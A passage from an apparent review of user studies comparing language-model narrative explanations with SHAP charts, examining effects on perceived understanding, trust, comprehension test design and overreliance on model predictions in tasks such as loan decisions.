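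Participants rated the narrative alone higher than the chart on a five-point scale for being understandable (4.3 against 3.3), satisfying, convincing and suitable for communicating predictions to others. Average agreement that the explanation "increased my trust in the model's prediction" was 3.3 for the chart, 3.8 for the narrative and 4.2 for both together, but only the difference between the chart and the combination was statistically significant. A study of 20 people could easily miss a real difference of half a point, so this does not show that a narrative alone leaves trust unchanged.

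The combination scored higher than the chart on all eight items, but higher than the narrative on only one, suitability for communicating. So these specialists gained a good deal from having the narrative added to the chart, and showed little sign of missing the chart when they had only the narrative. Nineteen of them also agreed that narratives were a useful addition, but as in survey 2, this was a yes/no question with no competing option.

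In the largest experiment on added text, by Truss and colleagues, 128 people rated seven charts with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The increase in perceived understanding was statistically significant for every chart, including the SHAP chart for a single patient. An earlier run with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o found similar increases of 0.43 in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust.

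Each outcome was measured with a single statement. The statement for understanding was "I understand how the model works". The one for trust was about the model's prediction, although three of the seven charts described the model's overall behaviour and showed no individual prediction.

Results also varied widely between participants. Perceived understanding rose for 55.5% of them, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%. The median change for both outcomes was 0.14 points, equivalent to a person's rating rising by one point on one of the seven charts.

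Participants rated all seven charts in one format and then again in the other, and half of them started with the text. The appendix compares only the first set of ratings, made before anyone had seen the other format. Understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text (interval 0.11 to 0.59), but trust was only 0.10 points higher (−0.13 to 0.32). The interval for trust includes the main result of 0.26, so the two analyses do not conflict. But as Truss and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence for higher trust depends on ratings from people who had already seen the other format.

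It also seems doubtful that many participants read the texts closely. The median time on a page, including the time for entering ratings, was 21.4 seconds without the text and 22.7 seconds with it. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap has about 200 words, which would take most adults more than half a minute to read, yet the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds. Even so, perceived understanding increased most for this chart, by 0.53 points. Participants may have skimmed the text for the one sentence they needed, or its presence alone may have reassured them. In the run with GPT-4o, people spent nearly twice as long on pages with text, and Truss and colleagues do not explain the difference.

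The failed attention checks are a less serious weakness. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three checks, and 41 failed the one that asked whether 2010 came after 1990. The researchers suspect that question was faulty, because 27 of the 41 passed the other two checks. Among the 75 who passed all three, the increases were slightly larger (0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust), so careless answers do not explain the result.

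The other concern is that the prompt asked for a mention of accuracy improvements, and such figures could raise trust by themselves. Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, two favourable and one unfavourable. With those three charts excluded, understanding still rose by 0.33 points and trust by 0.22, so the figures cannot account for most of the effect.

However, the same prompt required every text to end with how the explanation helps real users, and gave "fewer false alarms" as an example. This requirement could have made all seven texts sound favourable, and leaving out three does not remove that influence. A fairer test of trust would use text that explains the chart without recommending it.

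### Does understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues also examined whether trust rose because people felt that they understood more. They used a mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of the text on trust into a part that goes through perceived understanding and a direct part:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on understanding × link between understanding and trust)

0.255 = 0.016 + (0.351 × 0.682)

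Perceived understanding rose by an average of 0.351 points. When one person's understanding rating rose by a point more than another's, their trust rating tended to rise by 0.682 points more. Multiplying these numbers gives an indirect effect on trust of 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.38. The remaining direct effect is close to zero, so perceived understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the increase in trust.

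This does not establish that understanding caused the trust. The researchers randomized the order in which people saw the text, but could not randomize how well people felt they understood. Someone who enjoyed reading a fluent paragraph might have rated both understanding and trust higher for that reason alone, and the calculation would give the same result. Trust could also come first, if believing a prediction makes people feel that they understand it. Even if feeling that they understood did increase people's trust, that feeling could have been mistaken.

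### When more trust is an improvement

A higher trust rating is good only if users were trusting the model too little. Suppose a loan officer and a bank's model disagree about 100 applicants, so exactly one of them is right each time. A new explanation increases the officer's trust, and the officer switches to the model's answer in 20 of these cases but is no better at telling when the model is right.

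Suppose a bank officer changes 20 of 100 decisions about applicants to match a model's predictions. If the model is right about 70 of the 100 applicants, the officer can expect to correct 14 decisions and spoil 6. If it is right about only 40, the officer can expect to correct 8 and spoil 12. The officer could give the same answers on a trust survey in either case.

An explanation is more useful if it helps the officer tell good predictions from bad ones, so that trust rises for some cases and falls for others. If a story shows that the model relied on an overdraft the applicant has since paid off, the officer should trust that prediction less. Truss and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations reduced trust because they exposed a model's limitations. In such a case, a lower trust rating would be a success, and a format that raised trust equally for right and wrong predictions would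 have failed.

None of these surveys reports trust separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The closest item is Zytek and colleagues' statement about knowing when to trust the algorithm, on which prose scored 0.77 points higher. But this item records people's opinion of their own judgement, which they could hold without being able to identify any wrong predictions. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-finding tasks, and measures of how often people follow the model.

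## Testing what users understand

A loan officer who feels sure about an explanation may still have misread it, so researchers test understanding by asking questions about the model or the explanation and scoring the answers. The choice of questions matters because some are easier to answer from a narrative and others from a chart.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers have no agreed test of whether someone understands a model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people picked the most important feature, worked out the model's output for given inputs, or predicted how a change would affect the output. Most comprehension questions fall into the four kinds below. The examples use the invented loan applicant, whose estimated risk of default is 57%.

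| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | Which feature lowered the estimate? | Credit history |
| Recognizing a summary | Which sentence best explains the estimate? | "An overdrawn account and unemployment outweighed a good credit history" |
| Predicting the effect of a changed input | What would the estimate be if the account were in credit? | Depends on the model; the contributions alone don't settle it |
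| Knowing what the numbers mean | What does +0.12 for unemployment mean? | Unemployment accounts for 12 points of the gap between this estimate and the average |

Someone who read only the invented story couldn't say which feature lowered the estimate, because the story leaves out the credit history. Someone reading a chart could identify that feature by finding the bar that extends left.

Questions about changed inputs are the hardest to mark fairly. A SHAP contribution describes the effect of the applicant's current value, not of other values. Suppose a 48-month repayment period adds 0.08 to an estimate. The model might treat 36 months in exactly the same way, or as much safer, and the 0.08 is compatible with both. Someone who predicts that a shorter loan will reduce the estimate is probably using general knowledge about lending. (Some researchers give prediction tasks to LLM judges, which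 does not test human readers at all.)

Users can find the largest number in an explanation without knowing what the numbers mean. In the cancer-risk experiment by Rago and colleagues, most participants could name the most important feature, but most could not pick the right definition of the percentages.

Researchers can also ask people to tick every feature that influenced a prediction. The answers need two scores: precision, the share of ticked features that were in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's features that the person ticked. If someone ticks the account, unemployment, age and housing for the invented applicant, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. The low precision suggests this reader is adding features based on their own ideas about who defaults.

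### Stories and SHAP plots in a credit survey

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues is the most direct test of stories against charts because it had human readers, used stories that narrated real SHAP values, and asked four questions, three of which had a known correct answer. The 68 lay participants played a bank employee evaluating a model's decisions about loan applicants. They answered each question twice, once with a story by GPT-4 and once with a SHAP plot.

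The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row, where it shows how many people made the same decision as the model. The p-values are the published ones. The 95% intervals are rough calculations from the percentages.

| Task | Story | SHAP plot | Difference in points (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 (35.7 to 64.3) | < .001 |
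| Predict the effect of two features rising or falling | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 (−0.3 to 32.6) | .029 |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 (−10.2 to 21.9) | .237 |
| Make the credit decision | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.0 (−16.7 to 16.7) | .500 |

Stories did better on all three comprehension questions, but only the result for the summary question is strong. Martens and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in favour of stories. A two-sided test, which also checks whether stories do worse, would double the p-value for the prediction question to about .057, just above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers had reasons to expect stories to do better, but a bank considering a switch also needs to know whether they might do worse.

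The same 68 people answered with both the story and the plot, but the published p-values match a test that assumes two separate groups. A paired test would have been more suitable. It would compare the number of people who were right only with the story to the number who were right only with the plot. These numbers can't be calculated from the percentages, so it isn't clear whether a paired test would strengthen or weaken the result for prediction.

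A bigger problem is that each of the eight questions was about a different loan applicant. The story and the plot for the summary question therefore described different people, and one applicant's reasons may have been easier to summarize. Researchers usually deal with this by showing half the participants applicant A as a story and applicant B as a plot, and showing the other half the reverse. Martens and colleagues do not describe doing this. A difference between two applicants seems unlikely to explain all of a 50-point gap, but it could easily explain a gap of 6 or 16 points.

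### Why the summary question favoured stories

A likely reason for the 50-point gap is that GPT-4 had to end every story with a summary, while plot readers had to work one out for themselves. One story, about a rejected applicant, ends by naming the account status, employment status, savings and loan amount as the factors that "tipped the balance". Someone who has just read this only needs to pick the answer option that resembles it.

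This is an inference from the materials, and Martens and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, stories should have a smaller lead on the two questions that the closing summary doesn't answer, and they did, at 16 and 6 points. The average lead across all three comprehension questions is 24 points, but it falls to 11 without the summary question. This pattern fits the inference but doesn't prove it, because the questions also differed in other ways. For instance, people with a plot already got 61.7% on the matching question, which left less room for a story to improve on it.

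Removing the last sentence from half of the stories would be a simple test. If accuracy on the summary question fell most of the way from 84% towards 34%, the closing sentence would account for most of the difference, and a bank could get much of the benefit by printing that sentence under its chart. If accuracy stayed high, the rest of the story must help people combine the reasons.

The formats were nearly tied on the matching question, which is the closest to looking up a stated fact. This is consistent with the idea that lay people can read individual facts off a SHAP plot reasonably well but have trouble combining them.

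The prediction question has a different weakness, which is that a story can help readers answer it from general knowledge. Martens and colleagues marked the answers against the model's actual behaviour, which a SHAP value for one applicant does not fully reveal. If a story explains that unemployment leaves no steady income, readers will expect the model to favour applicants with jobs, and they will be right whenever the model's behaviour matches common sense. These readers may have learned something about lending in general but little about this model.

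Testing users on predictions that contradict common sense would show whether they learned from the explanation or guessed. In the credit example that Cedro and Martens used, an age of 22 lowered the estimated risk, although many people would expect youth to raise it. A reader who correctly describes that effect has learned it from the explanation.

On the credit decision, 30 of the 68 people agreed with the model in each format. Martens and colleagues correctly argue that people can understand a model's reasons and still decide differently. Participants also read in the question that their bank accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness, so some may have applied a stricter standard than the model's.

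### Reading time and accuracy

People took about a minute per question and were 10.6% slower with stories, which is roughly six seconds. Martens and colleagues used Poisson regressions to examine whether people who took longer also answered more accurately. In this kind of regression, each extra second multiplies the expected accuracy by a constant factor:

expected accuracy after t extra seconds = expected accuracy × e^(b × t)

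For stories, b was 0.00059 and statistically significant (p < .05). An extra minute of reading would therefore multiply accuracy by about 1.036, raising the average on the three comprehension questions from 72% to just under 75%. Stories took six seconds longer to read, which would add about a quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy on these questions averaged 24 points higher with stories, so longer reading explains almost none of their advantage.

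The regressions reported by Martens and colleagues give no reason to think that extra time improves decisions more with narratives than with plots. The coefficient for time was slightly higher for plots (b = 0.00061) than for narratives, but it was not statistically significant (p > .1) because it was estimated less precisely. Martens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extra time improves decisions with narratives but not with plots.

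The contrast between plots and stories was clearer for confidence. People who spent longer on a plot were less confident in their answers (b = −0.00045, reported as significant), while confidence hardly changed with time spent on a story (b = −0.00014). Martens and colleagues suggest that more time with a plot might confuse people, but it is at least as likely that people who were already confused took longer. The researchers did not control how long anyone spent on a question, so the regressions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

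The type of plot may matter too. Martens and colleagues showed data scientists a force plot in their third survey but refer only to a "SHAP plot" in the fourth. Collaris, Liang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people on the size and sign of contributions and how they add up. Participants did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots but seemed to do worse with force plots. A story that outperforms a force plot might therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, over a bar chart.

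### The same contributions in words and in colour

The survey leaves open what happens when a text and a visual explanation contain the same information. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with 124 people. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that affect one another's probabilities. One network in the experiment was about Dermascare, an invented skin condition that people may get from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen.

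The explanations described how much each observed fact, or finding, contributed to the probability of the condition. The researchers measured this by comparing the probability with and without the finding, given everything else known. This is similar to the Occlusion-1 method in the cancer experiment. In one case, learning that a person had used the sunscreen raised the probability by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen use made a visit to the beach more likely, which added 32 points, while the sunscreen's direct effect subtracted 4.

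In the text version, the finding "moderately increases" the probability through two connections. The visual version coloured the finding and the arrows to show the direction and size of each effect, and animations followed the same connections one by one. The researchers wrote the texts by hand from templates. Because the texts are direct statements rather than stories, the experiment compares words with pictures and provides little evidence about stories.

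Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive a text explanation, a visual one, both or neither. Participants had to get at least half the questions right in a tutorial on Bayesian networks before going on, and then practised with the type of explanation they had been assigned. They earned 25p for each correct answer, and the median participant spent 54 minutes on the experiment. They were better trained and probably better motivated than participants in most surveys about explanations.

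The table gives the odds ratio for a correct answer in each comparison. The intervals in the last column are rough, calculated from the published standard errors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Question about | Text and neither | Visual and neither | Both and neither | Text and visual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much a finding contributes | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 1.79 (1.06 to 3.02) |
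| How findings affect one another's contributions | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1.45 (0.82 to 2.57) |
| Which connections matter, and how much | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.90 (0.49 to 1.62) |

Users understood much more with any of the three kinds of explanation than with none. The differences between text and visuals were much smaller, and the visual group did slightly better on connections. The text group may have done better on contributions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .165) after Nyberg and colleagues corrected for the few false positives that so many comparisons are likely to produce.

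The test's wording also favoured the text group, because the questions and answer options were in words. Text readers could look in their explanation for the same phrase as in an answer option, such as "greatly increases", while the visual group had to use a colour scale to translate a shade of green into words. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. The text group had another advantage, because the visual group happened to have the lowest average score on a test of spatial reasoning (0.43 out of 1, against 0.54 for the text group and 0.60 for those who saw both). Adjusting for this did not change the researchers' conclusions.

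Text therefore seems unlikely to have a large general advantage over charts, at least among people who have had some practice with the charts. In the credit survey too, text had its largest advantage on questions where the answer options resembled the text's wording. A fairer test would include some questions with visual answers, such as choosing which of four bar charts fits the explanation.

The group with both formats had the highest odds of a correct answer in every row. It clearly did better than the visual group on contributions (odds ratio 2.40, p = .007). Nyberg and colleagues also report a significant advantage over text alone on connections, but their appendix gives a p-value of .075 for the same comparison, so this result is borderline.

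None of the explanations significantly improved answers to the three questions that required people to reason from an explanation to a new case. One of these asked how the probability of the skin condition would change if the person had also eaten a brand of ice cream sold mainly at the beach. To answer it, people had to notice that the ice cream made a beach visit more likely and then apply what they had read about the beach. People could report what an explanation contained, in words or in colour, without being able to use it this way. The researchers attribute this to the limited training.

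Prose has most clearly improved people's ability to recognize the main reasons for a prediction, though a closing summary may have caused this improvement. Only one borderline result suggests that prose helps people predict the effect of changing an input. Neither experiment tested whether prose helps people understand what a SHAP number means, and it may teach this poorly if it leaves the numbers out.

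### Conclusions the explanation does not support

People can also understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested for this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four types of explanation for a model that classified people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree.

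With each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation, so it was either true or false. The other was about something the explanation left open, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. People could use it to check whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered it.

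The table shows how many people judged each kind of statement correctly. The figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the published regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Form | Stated information | Unstated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the prediction changes as two features vary | Diagram | 85% | about 24% |
| Overall importance of each feature | Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
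| Smallest change that would alter the prediction (counterfactual) | Text | 53% | 39% |
| Structure of the whole model | Tree diagram, or equation and table | 50% | about 27% |

With the bar chart, people were right about 20% of the time, well below the third expected from random guessing. So most of them thought the chart showed the direction of the effects, rather than just being unsure about it.

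Part of the problem may be that people dislike choosing "cannot infer". On average, participants chose it 1.9 times out of eight, although it was correct four times. In everyday life, a question about a chart can usually be answered from the chart, and some participants may have assumed the same here. Xuan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that people were making an effort rather than falling back on the easiest option, which could also be true.

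These results don't show that text protects people from such errors. The counterfactual was the only explanation in plain text and had the best result for unstated information, but its content also differed from that of the others. Xuan and colleagues deliberately showed each type of explanation in its most common form, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of form from that of content.

The results raise a problem for the credit survey. Martens and colleagues marked people correct for predicting what would happen if two features rose or fell, whereas Xuan and colleagues counted a similar prediction, made from a chart of overall importance, as a mistake. The cases differ in that SHAP values have a sign and the bars in that chart did not. But the sign applies only to the applicant's current value, so a careful reader of a SHAP plot might reasonably have wanted to answer "cannot infer".

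Narratives add a further risk, because the language model can put an unsupported conclusion directly into the text, as GPT-4 did with its guess about the Portuguese pupil's romantic relationship. If a researcher wrote the test questions from that story, a reader who repeated the guess would get a point for comprehension. The answers should come from the attribution and the model, and the options should include "cannot infer". For the invented loan applicant, a test could use these three statements:

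- Unemployment raised the estimate by more than the credit history lowered it. (True)
- The credit history was the main reason for the high estimate. (False)
- Finding a job would reduce this applicant's chance of defaulting by 12 percentage points. (Cannot infer)

A reader who understands the attribution should get all three right. Someone who treats contributions as causes will get the last one wrong, so it is particularly useful for testing narrative explanations.

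*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes addressing such misreadings by pairing explanations, so that one clears up misconceptions the other is likely to cause. A bank could apply this to a chart of contributions by adding a second explanation showing what the model would estimate if the overdraft were paid off. The bank would have to run the model again, because the chart doesn't contain that estimate.

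### Confidence, ease and preference

In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants were on average less confident about statements that went beyond what an explanation contained. They rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 for these statements and 72 for statements about stated information. But participants who got the unstated information wrong were more confident than those who got it right, and this difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and for the structure of the model. With stated information, those who were right were more confident, so confidence was a fair guide to being correct.

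Participants also found the bar chart and the diagram of two features easier to understand than the other two explanations. They read these two most accurately, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Xuan and colleagues therefore call comprehension a double-edged sword.

Their data support a weaker version of this claim. The pattern comes from four types of explanation, each tested with one item on stated information and one on unstated information, so an unusually tempting statement about the bar chart could have produced much of it. The pattern also doesn't appear when comparing individual participants, since those who understood more of the stated information did not do significantly better or worse on the unstated information (p = .10). Understanding an explanation well doesn't seem to make people more likely to misread it or to protect them much from doing so.

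Users' preferences are also an unreliable guide to what they understand. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which lay people could prefer certain complex explanations to simpler ones even though they misinterpreted them. A bank that let its customers vote on a format could therefore choose one they misread.

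Their newer study was about an app for people with chronic pain. The app recommended exercises and advice based on what users wrote about an episode of pain, and explained each recommendation with a text, a chart or both. The chart showed how much each theme in the user's entry, such as negative emotions, contributed to the recommendation. The text named the main theme and gave a medical reason, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce them. Rules based on experts' advice produced the recommendations, and the researchers worked with ergonomists to improve the texts, so the study did not use a language model to put attributions into words.

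Each of the 262 participants used the app first with either a text or a chart, then with both. They strongly preferred the combination, but except on usefulness, they rated the three versions' explanations about the same, including on trust and transparency. Adding the text to the chart helped more than adding the chart to the text, possibly because the text gave a medical reason that the chart lacked. The questionnaires did not test whether participants read the chart's bars correctly.

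While designing the app, Szymanski and colleagues also asked people to think aloud as they looked at different explanations. Most favoured a chart of contributions because it gave them a complete overview. Text appealed particularly to people whose recommendation matched what they had expected, because it gave them more information about something they agreed with. If bank staff react the same way, they will be most satisfied with a story when it supports a decision they were about to make anyway, and this would raise the story's score in a satisfaction survey.

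## Measuring when users follow the model

Staff who understand an explanation may still follow the model when it is wrong. In the credit survey by Martens and colleagues, people agreed with the model equally often whether they saw a story or a SHAP plot. But an overall agreement rate is a poor guide to the quality of their decisions because it counts any overreliance as agreement. Researchers therefore need to count agreement with right and wrong predictions separately.

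### How gains and losses can cancel out

Suppose a model is right about 70% of loan applicants. Bank staff who see only its predictions follow 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They can only lend or refuse, so anyone who rejects a wrong prediction makes the right decision:

accuracy = (share right × rate of following right predictions) + (share wrong × rate of rejecting wrong predictions)

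0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68

The bank then adds a paragraph of prose to each prediction. Staff now follow 85% of the right predictions and 72% of the wrong ones:

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.679, or about 0.68

For 1,000 applicants, these invented rates give the following numbers:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (out of 700) | 560 | 595 |
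| Wrong predictions rejected (out of 300) | 120 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 680 | 679 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 180 | 216 |
| All predictions followed | 740 | 811 |

The prose turns 35 wrong decisions into correct ones and 36 correct ones into wrong ones, so accuracy barely changes even though overreliance rises by 12 percentage points. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the prose made no difference. If it measured only overall reliance, it would see a rise from 74% to 81% but could not tell whether that was good or bad.

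The problem gets worse as models improve. When a model is right 70% of the time, each extra percentage point of following right predictions offsets 2.3 extra points of following wrong ones. When it is right 90% of the time, each point offsets nine. Accuracy can rise while people's judgement deteriorates. Staff in this example who followed every prediction would be right 70% of the time instead of 68%, without judging any of the predictions. The gap between how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones is a better sign of judgement. The prose reduced this gap from 20 points (80 − 60) to 13 (85 − 72).

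Agreement with a model does not always mean reliance, since a loan officer might have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the prediction and let them change their minds. They count only the cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. This isolates the model's influence, but deciding first may also change how much people rely on the model. In a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin disease, described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Overreliance rates from studies where people decide first are therefore not comparable with rates from studies where they see the AI's output first.

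### Narratives with three levels of persuasion

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Laura Marusich of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues tested narratives on 320 people. Half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. For each task, 40 people saw predictions alone, 40 saw them with a neutral narrative, 40 with a mildly persuasive one and 40 with an extremely persuasive one.

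GPT-4o predicted each outcome from a description of the person and explained its prediction in the same response. Its predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes. For the extreme version, it was prompted to use propaganda and logical fallacies. In one explanation, it praised a manager for "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

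Each participant decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right. The narratives appeared word by word, with the answer buttons only at the end, so participants had more reason to read the text than they would on an ordinary screen.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive narratives would make decisions worse. Reliance did differ (p = .03). People followed the model significantly more with neutral narratives than with predictions alone (p = .03), while the increase for mildly persuasive narratives was borderline. The extreme narratives had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. A bank would presumably use neutral narratives, so it should not assume that avoiding persuasive language will prevent extra reliance.

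The researchers then measured reliance separately for correct and wrong predictions. With predictions alone, people followed correct predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With narratives, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The analysis was exploratory and shown as a graph without a significance test, so it suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

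The flat accuracy is compatible with this pattern. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If following increases more for wrong predictions than for right ones, that gain can disappear.

Marusich and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Confidence is well calibrated when people are more often right on the decisions they feel surer about. Calibration was better for incomes than for students, but there was no sign that narratives improved or harmed it.

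Response times varied (p = .03), mainly because people took much longer to decide after reading an extreme narrative. These times exclude the wait while the words appeared on the screen, so in practice any of the narratives would take longer than the published comparison implies.

Of the 80 people who saw predictions alone, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the model, as were 25 of the 80 (31%) who saw neutral narratives. The figures were lower for mildly persuasive narratives (18 people, or 23%) and extreme ones (19 people, or 24%), but the differences were not statistically significant.

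The experiment had no chart condition, so it cannot show whether a bank should replace a chart with prose. GPT-4o was also explaining its own prediction rather than narrating a SHAP output, which may affect reliance. In one neutral example, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a woman who worked 28 hours a week. Its explanation mentioned the short hours but discounted them because executives often receive bonuses and stock options. A SHAP list might have shown the hours as a negative contribution, and a faithful narration would have kept it negative. Readers would then have seen at least one reason to doubt the prediction.

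### More following without better judgement

Newer language models have produced a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Participants saw GPT-5.1's verdict on each car, based on photographs and technical data, and half also read its reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that GPT-5.1 was right exactly 75% of the time.

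| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right verdicts | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong verdicts | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Explanations increased accuracy by 2.9 points (one-sided p = .025), which looks better than the result for narratives about income and students, but there is no good evidence that the explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Although people followed right verdicts significantly more often with explanations (p = .007) and the increase for wrong verdicts was not significant (p = .515), the two increases did not differ significantly from each other.

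Most of the gain could have come from people following the AI more often overall. The AI was right 75% of the time, so if people had followed both right and wrong verdicts 4.7 percentage points more often, accuracy would have risen by about 2.4 points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 4.7). Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the groups, so every group would have done better on average by accepting every verdict. In a task like this, almost anything that makes the AI more persuasive will also make people more accurate.

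Additions other than prose can also persuade users. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. People followed the overall verdict more when these two agreed, even though the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not predict whether the overall verdict was right. Overall, showing the separate verdicts raised the rate of following wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%.

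In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations of a language model's answers made people agree more often with both correct and incorrect answers. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw an explanation were right only 17.2% of the time, less often than without one. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators who screened entries to a social impact competition made better decisions with AI recommendations alone. Adding narratives made them follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions.

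The skin disease experiment also included visual explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists four versions: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map of the important regions, and an explanation by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that persuasive prose made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica. The language model was explaining another model's prediction, as in narrating SHAP values, but a heat map on a photograph is very different from a SHAP chart.

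### The cost of checking

People can follow a wrong prediction even when the explanation could help them spot the mistake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They check when it is easy or when a mistake would have serious consequences. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the prediction.

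In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also explained its suggestion by showing a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

In Study 2, half of the 340 participants saw the path highlighted on the maze, and the other half read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on). Overreliance was clearly higher with the written directions in both medium and large mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. The comparison between highlighted and written paths was not fully randomized, because the researchers reused the highlight group from Study 1 and recruited the written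 group afterwards.

Their other studies support the idea that effort and rewards matter:

- Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in the small or medium ones.
- Overreliance fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

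Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* applies the same reasoning to earlier experiments. Explanations probably made little difference in easy tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, because people could do them just as quickly without help. In harder tasks, the explanations were often as complex as the task itself.

On this account, neither prose nor charts should always be better. Prose should reduce overreliance when it makes checking easier, for instance by translating the money-mule system's obscure variable names into ordinary language. A chart should do better when users need to compare several contributions or find an opposing one, since they can do that at a glance. The result should also depend on the reader, because a data scientist can check a force plot with much less effort than a new loan officer.

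The maze result is weak evidence against narrative explanations because the text was a list of directions, a particularly tedious kind of direct text. Readers also had to match each word to a position in a picture, which favoured the highlights. Prose would not have the same disadvantage with a loan application, which already consists of words and numbers.

The path in the maze exposed the AI's error, but feature attributions, such as those in a SHAP chart, can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. A chart can show that an overdraft added 0.20 to an applicant's estimated risk, but not whether the applicant will default. A loan officer needs information beyond the attribution to have a good reason to reject the prediction, and prose that only makes the attribution quicker to read does not add that information.

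The effort of checking also doesn't easily explain why people relied on the model more with neutral narratives than with predictions alone. If they had only found the text too much work to check, they should have acted as if it weren't there, as they did with the written maze directions. A fluent list of reasons may instead persuade people that they don't need to check. The maze experiments provide little evidence on this, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features of the task that might affect trust.

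### A SHAP chart compared with text

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a SHAP chart with a language model's narrative of the same SHAP values and measured reliance separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The closest study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), compared a bar chart with a text explanation. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and then made a final prediction. Each participant judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them.

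The chart and the text gave the same SHAP information from the same model. The text described each feature's importance, so it was probably closer to direct text than to a story. The analysis included 74 people who saw the text, 63 who saw the chart, 72 who saw no explanation, and 74 who saw important data highlighted in colour. The last two groups came from an earlier round with a scripted AI, so comparisons with them are less reliable than the one between text and chart.

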